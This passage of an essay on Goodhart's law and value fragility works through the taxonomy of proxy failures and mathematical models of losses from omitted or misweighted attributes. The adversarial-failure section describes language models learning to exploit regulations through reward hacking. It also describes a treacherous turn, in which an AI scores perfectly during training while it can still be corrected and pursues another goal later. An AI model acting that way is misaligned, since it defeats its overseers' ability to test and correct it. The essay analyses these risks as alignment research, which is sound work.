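Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four and say that it "cannot be avoided". *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that it isn't Goodhart's law. If players' average ability rises with height across the whole range, then height is an imperfect measure of ability, but selecting players by height doesn't make it a worse one. The post would reserve the name for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes inevitable.

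The numerical example partly supports both sides. Among the top tenth of scores, the correlation between U and V falls from 0.89 to about 0.64 because the scores there vary less. The shrinkage factor stays at 0.8 throughout, so anyone who knew it could still predict U as accurately as before. The post mentions the fall in correlation but expresses doubt that this is what Garrabrant meant. Manheim replied that the joint paper explained the link between noise and extreme scores more clearly.

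This disagreement is partly about what "Goodhart's law" means, but it affects the argument for value fragility. The law always applies if it includes regressional failure, but it then usually predicts a good outcome that is somewhat worse than the proxy indicated. Someone who concludes from this that optimising a proxy always ends badly has changed the meaning of the law.

### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky coined the term *Goodhart's Curse* for the combination of Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse. He claims that a powerful agent optimising a proxy will in effect search for places where the proxy overestimates the true value. This can happen without any ill will, because the agent looks for high proxy scores, and these are unusually likely where the proxy is too high. A more powerful agent searches more possibilities, so it can find rarer and smaller flaws.

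One response is to make the AI uncertain about its goal, so that it treats its current values as an estimate and avoids outcomes that might be terrible. Yudkowsky replies that somebody still has to define what the AI is estimating. In his example, the designers define human values by reference to human brains, but get the definition subtly wrong. While the AI knows little about brains, it remains cautious and treats human protests as evidence about its goal. Later it scans a brain, resolves its uncertainty, and concludes that the definition favours feeding people heroin. It then learns nothing more about its goal from people shouting "stop!", so they lose the protection its uncertainty gave them.

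Yudkowsky conceded that nobody had yet convincingly worked out the exact conditions for the curse, and he credited Garrabrant with a counterexample. If U and V follow a joint bell curve and are positively correlated, choosing the highest V is the best strategy and will probably yield a very high U. Selection generally favours overestimates, but the chosen outcome is bad only if the errors grow faster than the true values at the top of the scale. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that whether this happens depends on how common very large errors are. The outcome can also be bad without any random error, if the relationship between V and U changes.

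### Extremal failure

In extremal failure, optimisation reaches outcomes where the relationship that people observed between proxy and objective no longer holds. It develops in steps.

1. People observe V and U under ordinary conditions and find that they rise together.
2. They adopt V as the proxy.
3. An optimiser looks for the highest V, which ordinary conditions rarely or never produce.
4. U can be low at those outcomes without having noticeably weakened the correlation that people observed, because there were so few such outcomes in the data.

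Garrabrant gives an example in which a goal and its proxy are correlated and follow a joint bell curve, but only outcomes within a certain distance of the average are possible. Suppose the goal U and the proxy V each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.89, and the limit is U² + V² ≤ 25. At V = 3, U is typically about 2.7, and the limit makes almost no difference. From about V = 3.7, the limit keeps U below what the correlation predicts. Fewer than one outcome in 10,000 has a V that high, so a sample of a few thousand would show almost nothing wrong. At V = 4.5, U cannot exceed 2.2. At the maximum, V = 5, U has to be exactly 0, so an optimiser that pushes V all the way up does no better on U than the average outcome.

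The human taste for sugar is a real example of a failing proxy. It evolved when sugar was scarce and a good sign of nutritious food. People who can get as much sugar as they like eat too much and become less healthy.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two reasons a proxy can fail outside the range in which it was observed. The proxy may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a slight curve, so its error grows outside that range. Or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as the relationship between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Better data from the observed range would help with the curve, but even a perfect fit to wind measurements near the ground would give wrong predictions higher up.

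The clearest sign is that U rises and then falls as optimisation pressure increases. This may come too late to be useful. Demski and Garrabrant warn that weak optimisation can give little or no sign of trouble before a sharp change. But a developer can check beforehand whether the chosen outcomes lie far outside the conditions in which anyone compared V with U.

The usual remedy is to accept a high score but not the highest, either by penalising departures from familiar outcomes or by using a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of actions. This requires knowing which outcomes are familiar enough to trust, and it gives up any real gains from unfamiliar ones. Setting the limit by trial and error is risky because stronger optimisation may keep improving the results until they suddenly collapse. Bayesian reasoning would help in principle, but Demski and Garrabrant doubt that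 anyone can rely on a prior to evaluate proposals that an optimiser has selected for scoring well under that same prior.

Manheim is more hopeful, and in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes regressional and extremal failures as mistakes that people should be able to avoid. That may be right for a developer who can stop early, but it is harder to see how it would apply to a system built to find plans nobody has tried.

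### Causal failure

In causal failure, V = U + X still holds, but somebody intervenes to raise V instead of selecting options that already score well. If a school picks the pupils with the highest test scores, a pupil who scores one point higher has, on average, 0.8 more of the ability the school cares about, as in the earlier numerical example. If a teacher adds a point to everyone's score, the score V rises by 1 and ability U does not change. Scores and ability are correlated because ability affects scores, and changing a score does not change ability.

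Manheim and Garrabrant list three places where an intervention can break the link:

- *The metric itself.* The teacher alters the grades.
- *A step between goal and metric.* Ability affects the metric only through some intermediate variable, and someone sets that variable directly. The metric then contains no further information about ability.
- *A shared cause.* Two test scores are correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, both scores may rise, but one score now predicts the other less well.

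This can happen even when nobody is mistaken about the causes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills. The model may be correct, but enough windmills will slow the wind.

The distinctive sign of causal failure is that it disappears when people only select among existing options. If naturally high scorers do well on the true objective but those whose scores somebody has raised do not, the failure is causal. The remedy is to select where possible, and otherwise to establish that the proxy causes the objective before intervening on the proxy. Selection is often impossible because no existing option is good enough. Inferring causes from data requires a roughly correct causal model among the candidates, which is the realizability problem again.

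Usually the only loss is wasted effort. Someone who practises basketball to grow taller, for example, does not become shorter. The loss can be serious when an intervention displaces something valuable, as in Garrabrant's example of a person who avoids doctors because people who hear no bad news about their health tend to be healthy. Even then, the loss is large because of what the intervention does or replaces, not because of the broken correlation alone.

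### Adversarial failure

Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own goal, W. The agent knows that someone will select for high V, so it arranges for high V to coincide with high W. If W and U compete for the same resources, selecting for V then reduces U.

This can be hard to detect in advance. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, V = U + X again, and X averages zero. The agent favours outcomes in which W and X are both high or both low. Its selection rule looks harmless because it is uncorrelated with W across the full range of outcomes. But when the regulator then selects for high V, it favours high X, and the agent's earlier selection means that it also favours high W, as the agent wanted.

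Yudkowsky notes that if regulators require a bank to hold capital reserves of 3% under a particular definition, accountants will adjust the balance sheet to reach the highest figure that the definition legally allows. The figure then becomes a much worse guide to whether the bank is stable. Sometimes the incentive creates the adversary. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

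AI systems can do what the accountants do. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in regulated settings can lead language models to exploit the regulations. This behavior emerges from the training and needs no prompting from an outsider.

The worry about more powerful AI is that the system being tested becomes the adversary. Suppose U is doing what people want indefinitely, and V is doing what they want during training, while they can still correct the system. An AI with some other goal W would have a reason to score perfectly on V and pursue W later, which alignment researchers call a treacherous turn. Demski and Garrabrant argue that such an adversary can arise without anyone building it on purpose, because a search through a rich enough space of programs is bound to find some that behave this way.

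The main signs of gaming are that the measure worked until people learned that their results depended on it, and that those who control the score gain from raising it. Comparing the score with a measure that nobody knew about can confirm that it was gamed. The simplest remedy is to keep the metric secret, since employees cannot game a metric they don't know, but Garrabrant doubted that secrecy would work against a superintelligent adversary. Demski suggests choosing partly at random, which makes manipulation less rewarding.

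Garrabrant's other idea was to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything. For example, a plan for reaching Mars as fast as possible might leave no time to build a hostile superintelligence on the way. It might also accelerate the passengers fast enough to kill them, which is an extremal failure. He called the approach "just all I have" and said it was not a good plan.

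### Which variants turn a small gap into a large loss

According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), the taxonomy distinguishes benign drift from optimisation that exploits the gap between the proxy and the goal. For estimating losses, it is more useful to compare the proxy's error at the chosen outcome with its typical error.

In the regressional example, the typical error is 0.5. Increasing the number of options from 1,000 to a million raises the chosen option's average error from 0.72 to 1.09, but also raises its true value from 2.90 to about 4.35. As long as errors stay this well behaved, a small gap means a small loss relative to what was attainable.

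Extremal failure has no such proportion, as Cross and colleagues showed with their catastrophic proxies. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom would also fail this way, because its preferences might look nearly human until it had the power to act on them without limit.

An adversary makes the worst cases more plausible. Cross and colleagues had to place the error by hand, but another agent may have a reason to put one somewhere harmful. Garrabrant notes that manipulating a few extreme outcomes is easier than manipulating all of them. The size of the loss then depends on how far W conflicts with U. A team loses one place to a player who lies about his height, whereas people could lose nearly everything to an AI that wanted all available resources for something else.

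Demski and Garrabrant expect the variants to appear roughly in this order as optimisation becomes more powerful: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. If they are right, developers will get most of their practice on the milder failures. Developers' success at correcting inflated estimates would then be weak evidence that they could handle a proxy that fails at the extremes, or a system that waits until testing is over to misbehave.

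## Working out the loss when the proxy omits something

We can know why a proxy fails without knowing how much is lost. One common error is to leave out something that matters, and a fairly simple model lets us calculate the loss in that case. Yudkowsky's three examples and the 48-hour target for GPs all involve this error.

The model comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). They compare the designer of an AI system to King Midas, whose wish left out part of what he wanted. He wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and he starved because his food did too. They also draw on the economics of contracts, where economists have long known that no contract can cover every circumstance.

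### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes. Each one measures something people care about, such as one person's well-being or the total amount of beauty.

- The true objective U depends on all L attributes and rises whenever any of them rises.
- A cost function C also rises with every attribute. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible, so at some point having more of one thing means having less of another.
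- Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.
- The proxy V depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. It omits the others.
- An optimiser moves the world from a starting state through feasible states towards the highest V it can reach. The model assumes nothing else about the route.

This covers only omission. It leaves aside proxies that include every attribute but weigh them wrongly, which Cross and colleagues model separately.

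### Why omitted attributes fall to their floor

In Theorem 1, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove by contradiction that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state.

1. Suppose that in the final state some omitted attribute k is above its floor.
2. Lower k slightly. V stays the same because it does not depend on k, but the cost falls, which frees some resources.
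3. Spend those resources on an attribute j that V does include. Because C is continuous, a small enough increase in j stays within the limit.
4. V is now higher than before, so the supposed final state did not have the highest V after all.

The optimiser lowers k because k uses resources, not out of hostility, and it will lower k enormously for a tiny rise in j. A reviewer notes in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had already made the point informally, writing that a system optimising only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

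Neth notes that the proof requires V to rise with the attributes it includes, but does not require U to rise with them. The theorem therefore also applies to proxies built from things with no value of their own, such as the number of papers a university department publishes.

The theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad. In an example from Neth with two attributes, x + y ≤ 5 and U = x + 2y. If both floors are zero, the best outcome puts everything into y, where each unit of resources adds more utility, giving U = 10. A proxy that counts only y leads to the same outcome, so omitting x loses no utility.

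### A content feed with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue r, the quality of engagement q, the diversity of content d and the well-being of the community w. The true objective is their sum, U = r + q + d + w. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents as r² + q² + d² + w² ≤ 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only r and q in the proxy.

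Each attribute in the example needs a minimum of zero, because an attribute's square rises with the attribute only when the attribute is positive. The best outcome then has all four attributes at 5, which gives U = 20. If the proxy is r + q, diversity and well-being fall to zero, r and q each reach √50 (about 7.07), and U ends at about 14.1. If the proxy is revenue alone, U ends at 10.

The same calculation works for any number of attributes. If U is the sum of L attributes and the proxy is the sum of J of them, the final state has √(J/L) times the value of the best one. Optimizing a proxy that includes 99 of 100 attributes therefore achieves 99.5% of the attainable value.

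Whether users end up worse off depends on the starting values. Suppose r and q start at 3 and d and w at 6, so that U is 18 and some resources are unused. An optimiser that uses those resources first raises r and q to about 3.74 each, which brings U to about 19.5. After that, it can raise r and q further only by taking resources from diversity and well-being, and U falls to 14.1. But if r and q start at 1 and d and w at 3, U starts at 8, and the same final state is an improvement of about 6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell started their simulation with high diversity and well-being, as a chronological or random feed might have. True value rose, levelled off and then fell below where it began, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

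### Multiplying instead of adding

Now suppose the true objective is the product of the four attributes, U = r × q × d × w. The best outcome still has all four at 5 and is worth 625. The proxy r + q still leads to the same final state, where diversity and well-being are zero, so U is zero.

| Number of attributes in the proxy | Final U if value is a sum | Final U if value is a product |
|---|---|---|
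| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 625 |

If value depends on 100 attributes and the proxy omits one, optimising the proxy loses half a per cent of the value when the attributes' contributions are added together, and all of it when they are multiplied. The optimiser, the resources and the final state are the same in both cases. Estimating the loss from an omission therefore requires some view of how the parts of value combine.

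The loss depends on whether more of the other attributes can make up for having none of the omitted one, not simply on whether the attributes are added or multiplied. A sum can lose nearly everything if the proxy omits the attribute that matters most. If well-being counts a hundred times as much as each of the other three attributes, the best outcome is worth about 1,000, and a proxy that omits only well-being ends at 17.3. A sum of logarithms also ranks outcomes exactly as the product does, and it falls without limit as any attribute approaches zero.

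The loss also depends on how low the attributes can fall. If none can fall below 1, maximizing the proxy r + q leaves r and q at 7 and the other two at 1. The sum is then 16, and the product is 49, about 8% of its maximum.

*No Easy Eutopia*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could affect the long-term future, suggests that the value of the future may be closer to a product of several factors. Total utilitarianism, which adds up the well-being in every life, already behaves this way, because on that view a very large future can be worth almost nothing if the wrong kind of beings fill it. On less demanding views, value might be the product of happiness, autonomy and diversity, so a future of happy, free clones would fall far short of the best.

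A toy model treats the value of a future as the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5 whatever N is, but the expected product is 1/2ᴺ, or about 0.03 with five factors. In the five-factor case, a future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48.

These figures describe a civilisation whose success on each factor is a matter of luck. Five factors at 0.9 each would multiply to 0.59. Forethought's comparison with individual lives also suggests a milder loss than a strict product would give. A person whose life goes well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression may be closer to the median in well-being than to the best lives. That is a large loss, but a median life still has value.

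Human value probably has some components that multiply together and others that add. Yudkowsky's universe of discoveries with nobody to enjoy them seems to be multiplied by zero, at least to anyone who thinks only experience has value. A future with less beauty but plenty of friendship and knowledge seems to lose only the value the missing beauty would have added. The damage from an omission would then depend mostly on which kind of component the designers left out.

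### When the proxy needs what it omits

Much of the model's result follows from its assumptions. In the same NeurIPS reviews, a reviewer complains that the requirement for functions to rise with every attribute is "doing a lot of work". For the cost function, this requirement means that every good thing always competes with every other for resources. In practice, some good things make others easier to produce. For example, a factory owner who cares only about output still has a reason to keep the workers healthy.

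An example with two attributes shows how much this changes. The proxy is x alone, both attributes have a floor of zero, and we compare two resource limits.

- Under x² + y² ≤ 100, the two attributes simply compete. The proxy drives y to zero and x to 10. The sum ends at 10 when it could have been 14.1, and the product ends at 0 when it could have been 50.
- Under x² + y² − xy ≤ 100, having some y makes x cheaper. The highest attainable x is about 11.5, and reaching it requires y to be about 5.8. The sum ends at 17.3 out of a possible 20, and the product at 66.7 out of a possible 100.

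In the second case, the omission reduces the product by a third instead of to zero, even though the proxy gives y no weight. This is presumably one reason crude measures often work tolerably well. But y survives only while it is the most efficient way to get more x. A factory owner who acquires machines that can run without workers no longer has that reason to look after the workers. More capable optimisers will tend to find more such substitutes, so even if two goods have always gone together, that is weak evidence that they will stay together.

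Another way to prevent the loss is to forbid the optimiser from changing anything the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the omitted attributes stay exactly as they were, and the proxy values the rest correctly given those levels, every gain in V is an equal gain in U. They concede that this is hard to require when the omitted attributes are many and unknown. A reviewer added that it may not be desirable, because if the proxy omits the height of a growing tree, the agent would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider updating the proxy as the world changes.

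### Losses without limit

The content feed loses at most half of its attainable value as long as the proxy contains at least one attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 concerns the possibility that the loss has no limit. Its central condition is *compactness*. For every level of value u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u, defined without the floors, must be compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, if the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either infeasible or worse than u.

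The theorem is that compactness holds if and only if the following is true. For any level u, however low, any proxy that omits something, and any attribute k that it omits, fully optimising the proxy brings U down to u or below if the floor of k is low enough.

The argument from compactness to unlimited loss extends the proof of Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest V among all feasible states worth at least u. If k is above its floor in that state, lowering k slightly and raising an included attribute gives a feasible state with a higher V. This new state must be worth less than u, because its V exceeds the maximum for states worth at least u. The highest values of V therefore all lie among states worth less than u, and an optimiser that keeps raising V ends up in one of them.

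Neth's example of happiness and beauty meets the condition. Its constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness, x. Lowering beauty, y, always frees some resources, but each further reduction frees less, and x can never exceed about 4.32. The final value of U therefore depends almost entirely on how far y can fall.

| Floor of beauty | Final happiness | Final U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
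| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Lowering the floor from −10 to −100 lets the optimiser give up another 90 units of beauty to gain less than a ten-thousandth of a unit of happiness.

The content feed behaves differently, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as an instance of Theorem 2. Pushing well-being below zero increases its square, which uses resources instead of freeing them. An optimiser with the proxy r + q would therefore leave well-being at zero, even if well-being could go far lower, and U would stop at 14.1.

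The feed seems the better model of most neglect, because ignoring people's well-being saves effort, while making them actively miserable usually takes some. Caging hens is one exception. It is cheaper than keeping them well, and the savings come from the bad conditions themselves, not merely from a lack of attention. Unlimited loss requires cases like this to go on indefinitely, with each further harm still saving something.

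Theorem 2 gives no reason to think that nearly right values lose everything. A NeurIPS reviewer paraphrased it as saying that going arbitrarily far avoids arbitrary harm only if there is a way of going arbitrarily far without it. That is a little unfair, since the theorem covers every proxy that omits something and every route an optimiser might take. But the theorem describes what would have to be true of the world for losses to be unlimited, and leaves open whether it is true.

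### Two objections to compactness

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why optimising proxies does harm.

Compactness is too weak a condition to predict harm because the harm depends on the floors. With both floors at zero, optimising happiness did harm from a start of x = y = 3 but not from x = y = 2, although compactness holds in both cases. Even the start at x = y = 2 would lead to a loss if beauty could fall to just below −0.26, because the final value would then be below the starting value of 4. Anyone using the theorem to predict harm would need to know how low each value can fall and roughly where it is now.

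The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every true objective that has a lower bound. If every state is worth at least some level u, then the set in the condition consists of all states with C(s) ≤ 0. Lowering an attribute never breaks the resource limit, so this set extends to minus infinity and is not compact.

That rules out a lot, since many people would say there is a limit to how bad a world can be, and Neth adds that utility functions without limits cause trouble for decisions under uncertainty. Value fragility requires only a future worth almost nothing, not unlimited badness. The multiplied version of the content feed can't fall below zero, so Theorem 2 doesn't cover it, yet it still loses everything.

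To show that proxies can fail without compactness, Neth replaces U = x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. This function ranks states in the same order as U, so optimising happiness still leads away from the best outcome and into the same corner.

But the size of the loss changes greatly. The best outcome is now worth 0.999 and the proxy's outcome 0.986, so the loss is little more than 1% of the scale. If we shift the curve by five units, so that its steep part falls between the two outcomes, they are worth about 0.84 and 0.32. The ranking is the same, but the loss is now more than half the scale.

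### Two balance conditions

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. Combined with Theorem 1, one guarantees a loss compared with the best outcome, and the other a loss compared with the starting point.

*Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible outcome that maximises U has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Fully optimising the proxy puts all omitted attributes at their floors, so it can't reach any of these outcomes, and the loss relative to them is above zero.

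Neth defends this with an analogy to bargaining. If the attributes were people dividing fixed resources, those the proxy omits would be absent from the talks, and a good settlement would still give them something. The analogy assumes much of what it is meant to support, because attributes have no claim to a share. An investor who wants the highest expected return may rightly put nothing into most funds. Minimal Balance fails in the example where U = x + 2y and the proxy counts only y, because the best outcome contains no x.

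Still, the condition will hold for most real proxies as long as the first units of each good thing are worth more than the last units of the others. But it guarantees little. For example, a feed with 100 attributes satisfies it when the proxy omits one, yet the loss is only half a per cent.

*Actual Balance* is more demanding. It requires that some omitted attribute k start above its floor, and that every feasible state with k at its floor be worse than the start. Unlike compactness, it distinguishes the two cases. It holds when happiness and beauty both start at 3, because the best state without any beauty is worth 4.25, less than the start's 6. It fails when both start at 2.

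Actual Balance is somewhat stricter than it needs to be. Suppose the content feed starts with r and q at 2 and d and w at 6, so that U is 16. A feed with no diversity, or one with no well-being, could still have a U of 17.3 if the other three attributes were at about 5.8 each, so Actual Balance fails. Yet optimizing the proxy r + q still lowers U to 14.1. Neth uses a weaker version in a proof, which only requires the start to be better than every feasible state in which all the omitted attributes are at their floors. That version handles this case correctly.

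Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. A department that maximises its publication count might gain by making each paper slightly less significant, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing significance altogether. Existing arrangements may also have reasons behind them that nobody has measured, which counts against changing them radically.

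The publication example is persuasive because research success is roughly the number of papers multiplied by their significance. Where value is closer to a sum, Actual Balance becomes less plausible as resources grow. If the resource limit in the content feed example rises from 100 to 10,000, optimizing the proxy r + q produces a value of about 141 when value is a sum, which is more than any state could reach under the old limit, but still produces zero when value is a product. A powerful AI might expand what is feasible by far more than this. Its omissions would then leave people worse off than today only if no quantity of other goods could replace what was omitted, or if its absence did harm that grew along with everything else.

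Neth sees it as an advantage that neither condition depends on exact amounts of value. Minimal Balance depends only on which outcomes are best, and Actual Balance only on how outcomes rank, so people who doubt that value has a precise scale can accept both. For the same reason, neither condition can be used to tell a small loss from a nearly total one. For example, the two S-shaped objectives rank all outcomes identically, and both satisfy Actual Balance when happiness and beauty start at 3. But the loss relative to the best outcome is about 1% of the scale with one objective and more than half with the other.

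## Working out the loss when the proxy has the wrong weights

Suppose the proxy rises with everything people care about, and its only fault is that it trades these things off at the wrong rates. Neth mentions a mild case, in which someone knows that two things matter but has no idea how much each matters, and adds them together. An optimiser will no longer drive something to its minimum just because the proxy ignores it, but the result can still be far from what people want.

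Cross and colleagues call this kind of proxy a *tradeoff proxy*. In their model, the feasible combinations of attributes form a bounded set, and U and V are continuous and rise whenever any attribute rises. The *efficient frontier*, also called the Pareto frontier, consists of the feasible combinations from which no attribute can rise unless another falls. They prove that an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some point on the frontier has a U of η or less, so the worst tradeoff proxy leads to the worst point on the frontier.

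One half of the proof relies on the fact that, from any point off the frontier, an optimiser could raise V by raising some attribute without lowering another. The highest V is therefore on the frontier, and no tradeoff proxy can do worse than the frontier's worst point.

The other half starts from that worst point. No feasible combination is higher on some attributes and lower on none, so some space just beyond the point is empty. Cross and colleagues fit a contour of V, a surface along which V is constant, into that space so that it touches the feasible set only at the worst point. Every other feasible combination then has a lower V.

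Their example is an AI system that buys a restaurant's ingredients and prepares its meals. Its training has made it care about the number of meals and about customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients cost more, so the frontier runs from a few excellent meals to many bad ones. According to the theorem, some tradeoff proxy is highest at the far end, where the system gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

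A proxy can rise with satisfaction and still lead the system to reduce satisfaction to zero. Suppose meals m and satisfaction s are each measured from 0 to 10, and the budget requires m² + s² ≤ 100. The proxy V = m + s²/40 rises with both, yet its maximum is at m = 10 and s = 0, because the first units of satisfaction add almost nothing to V. If the proxy were a weighted sum instead, the system would keep s at about 1 even if meals counted ten times as heavily as satisfaction. So the worst case here needs a rather peculiar proxy, in which each additional unit of satisfaction counts for more than the one before.

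Cross and colleagues show that, for some choices of U and V, a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible outcome, not just the worst on the frontier. This can happen only if the feasible set contains a point that no other point beats on every count and that beats no other point on every count. Take a diamond with corners at (0, 10), (4, 4), (6, 6) and (10, 0), and let U = x + 3y and V = 3x + y. V is highest at (10, 0), where U is 10, its lowest value in the diamond. At (0, 10), U is 30.

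They describe such shapes as "not terribly natural". One reason is that people can usually waste resources. If the restaurant can also serve nobody and please nobody, that outcome is worse than anything on the frontier. The frontier then excludes the worst feasible outcome, but it may still include one that is barely better.

Like their theorem about the thin spike, this one shows only that bad proxies exist. Cross and colleagues point out that estimating how likely such proxies are requires an assumption about which proxies training tends to produce. Assuming that training favours simple functions isn't enough, because a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. The theorem also puts no limit on how wrong the rates are, so it covers even a proxy that gives satisfaction a millionth of its true weight. To learn what *slightly* wrong weights do, we need to look at the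 frontier's shape.

### The shape of the frontier

Let a and b be the non-negative amounts of two good things. True value is U = 2a + b and the proxy is V = a + 2b, so the weights are swapped. The table shows what happens under four limits on resources.

| Limit | Best point (a, b) and its U | Proxy's point and its U | Share of value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 10 and b ≤ 10 | (10, 10), 30 | (10, 10), 30 | 100% |
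| a² + b² ≤ 100 | (8.9, 4.5), 22.4 | (4.5, 8.9), 17.9 | 80% |
| a + b ≤ 10 | (10, 0), 20 | (0, 10), 10 | 50% |
| a + 1.9b ≤ 10 | (10, 0), 20 | (0, 5.3), 5.3 | 26% |

In the first row, the two goods don't compete, so the frontier is a single point and the weights make no difference. In the second row, the frontier is a quarter circle, and the chosen point slides along it as the weights change. In the last two rows, the frontier is a straight line, and the chosen point jumps from one end to the other.

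A jump can still cause only a small loss, though. Suppose the weights are nearly equal, with U = 1.01a + b and V = a + 1.01b. Under a + b ≤ 10, the optimiser still swaps all of a for all of b, but people lose only 1% of the value because they find the two ends almost equally good. On the quarter circle, they lose about 0.005%.

This suggests a general limit on the loss, which is not in Cross and colleagues' paper. Suppose true value is a weighted sum of quantities that can't be negative, every true weight is positive, and each proxy weight is between 0.9 and 1.1 times the true one.

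- At the best outcome, V is at least 0.9 times U.
- The outcome with the highest V has a V at least as high as that.
- At the chosen outcome, U is at least V divided by 1.1.

The optimiser therefore keeps at least 0.9/1.1, or 82%, of the best attainable value. This holds for any number of attributes, any feasible set and any amount of optimisation pressure. In the table, the proxy's weights are between half and twice the true ones, which guarantees only 25%, and the last row comes close to that minimum. Plain addition, as in Neth's case, would have guaranteed 50%.

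This is fairly good news for anyone worried about value fragility. If total value is a weighted sum, and the designers include everything that matters at roughly the right weight, most of the value survives. But the guarantee fails if they omit even one thing, which gives it a weight of zero, or if some things are bad, so that their true weights are negative.

### Diminishing returns

Few people value each extra unit of something as much as the last. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers a robot that is uncertain which of two reward functions is right. The robot can stand on a left square or a right square, with a middle square between them. One reward function gives 1 for every turn on the left, and the other gives 1 for every turn on the right. The robot assigns the first a probability of 50.1% and the second 49.9%, and it can't get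 more information. With the reward functions weighted by these probabilities, the robot's best policy is to stay on the left forever.

Armstrong defends having the robot pick the likelier square and stay there. Someone who cares only about the right square, but doesn't know in advance which square will get the higher probability, should prefer this policy because alternating wastes turns in the middle. Armstrong thinks this result feels wrong partly because human preferences have diminishing returns, so a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both.

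In a second version, the reward for the next turn on a square falls to 1/(log n + 1) after n turns there. The best policy then returns to both squares infinitely often, as long as neither probability is zero. This is a weak guarantee, because with natural logarithms and a 90% probability on the left, the robot would still spend about 3,000 turns on the left before visiting the right square.

When returns diminish more steeply, the optimum is much closer to an even balance of a and b. In every row of the next table, the limit is a + b ≤ 10, people give a twice the weight of b, and the proxy again has these weights reversed.

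| Value of an amount x | Best split (a, b) | Proxy's split | Well-spent resources that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 5.0 |
| √x | 8, 2 | 2, 8 | 6.4 |
| log x | 6.7, 3.3 | 3.3, 6.7 | 7.9 |

The last column does not need a zero point. It gives the number of units that people would need, if they divided them as they wished, to do as well as they do with all 10 units under the proxy. With logarithms, the wrong weights waste about a fifth of the resources, and with straight lines they waste half. The square-root row is equivalent to the quarter circle, because writing a and b as squares turns the straight limit into a round one, so it also keeps 80% of the value.

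These results depend on the proxy having diminishing returns too, because that is what keeps an optimiser away from extreme outcomes. Diminishing returns in the true objective only make those outcomes worse. If true value is 2√a + √b but the proxy is a + 2b, the optimiser puts everything into b and gets only 45% of the maximum true value. With logarithms in place of the square roots, the loss has no limit.

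*When Goodharting is optimal* lists four conditions under which people needn't unduly fear Goodhart effects. The system must weight the candidate reward functions by their probabilities instead of maximising the likeliest one. The right function must be among the candidates, with no penalty to its probability. The candidates must be on comparable scales. If the right function has diminishing returns, the learning process must include them. Armstrong considers the second condition the hardest to meet, since proxies tend to be too simple and any preference for simplicity counts against the right function. A reader added that it might be quite hard to infer how fast returns diminish, and that getting the rate wrong could cause a slightly milder version of the same problem.

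If the conditions fail, a rounded frontier still helps. Suppose the robot can also reach a square that pays 0.7 under one reward function and 0.5 under the other. Its expected reward there is about 0.6, compared with 0.501 on the left, so it chooses the compromise. If the extra square instead pays 1.5 under one function and −0.1 under the other, the robot may choose it, and whoever wanted the second reward gets −0.1.

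### Mistaking a means for an end

A small error can also give something bad a positive weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes how this could happen to an AI assistant that learns from people's choices. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, the assistant should cook them more often. If she can't stand them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

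They then build the smallest example they can in which this confusion does serious harm. A system moves between three states, and people want to maximize its average reward per step.

- *The common state* pays 0. At each step the system can stay, or try to move on. An attempt succeeds with probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it was.
- *The means* pays −1. The system can stay there or move on to the end.
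- *The end* pays M, a large reward. The system always returns from there to the common state.

Let M = 20 and ε = 1/100. The right policy is to always move on. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average: 100 in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. The cycle earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step (19/102). The worst policy is to go to the means and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

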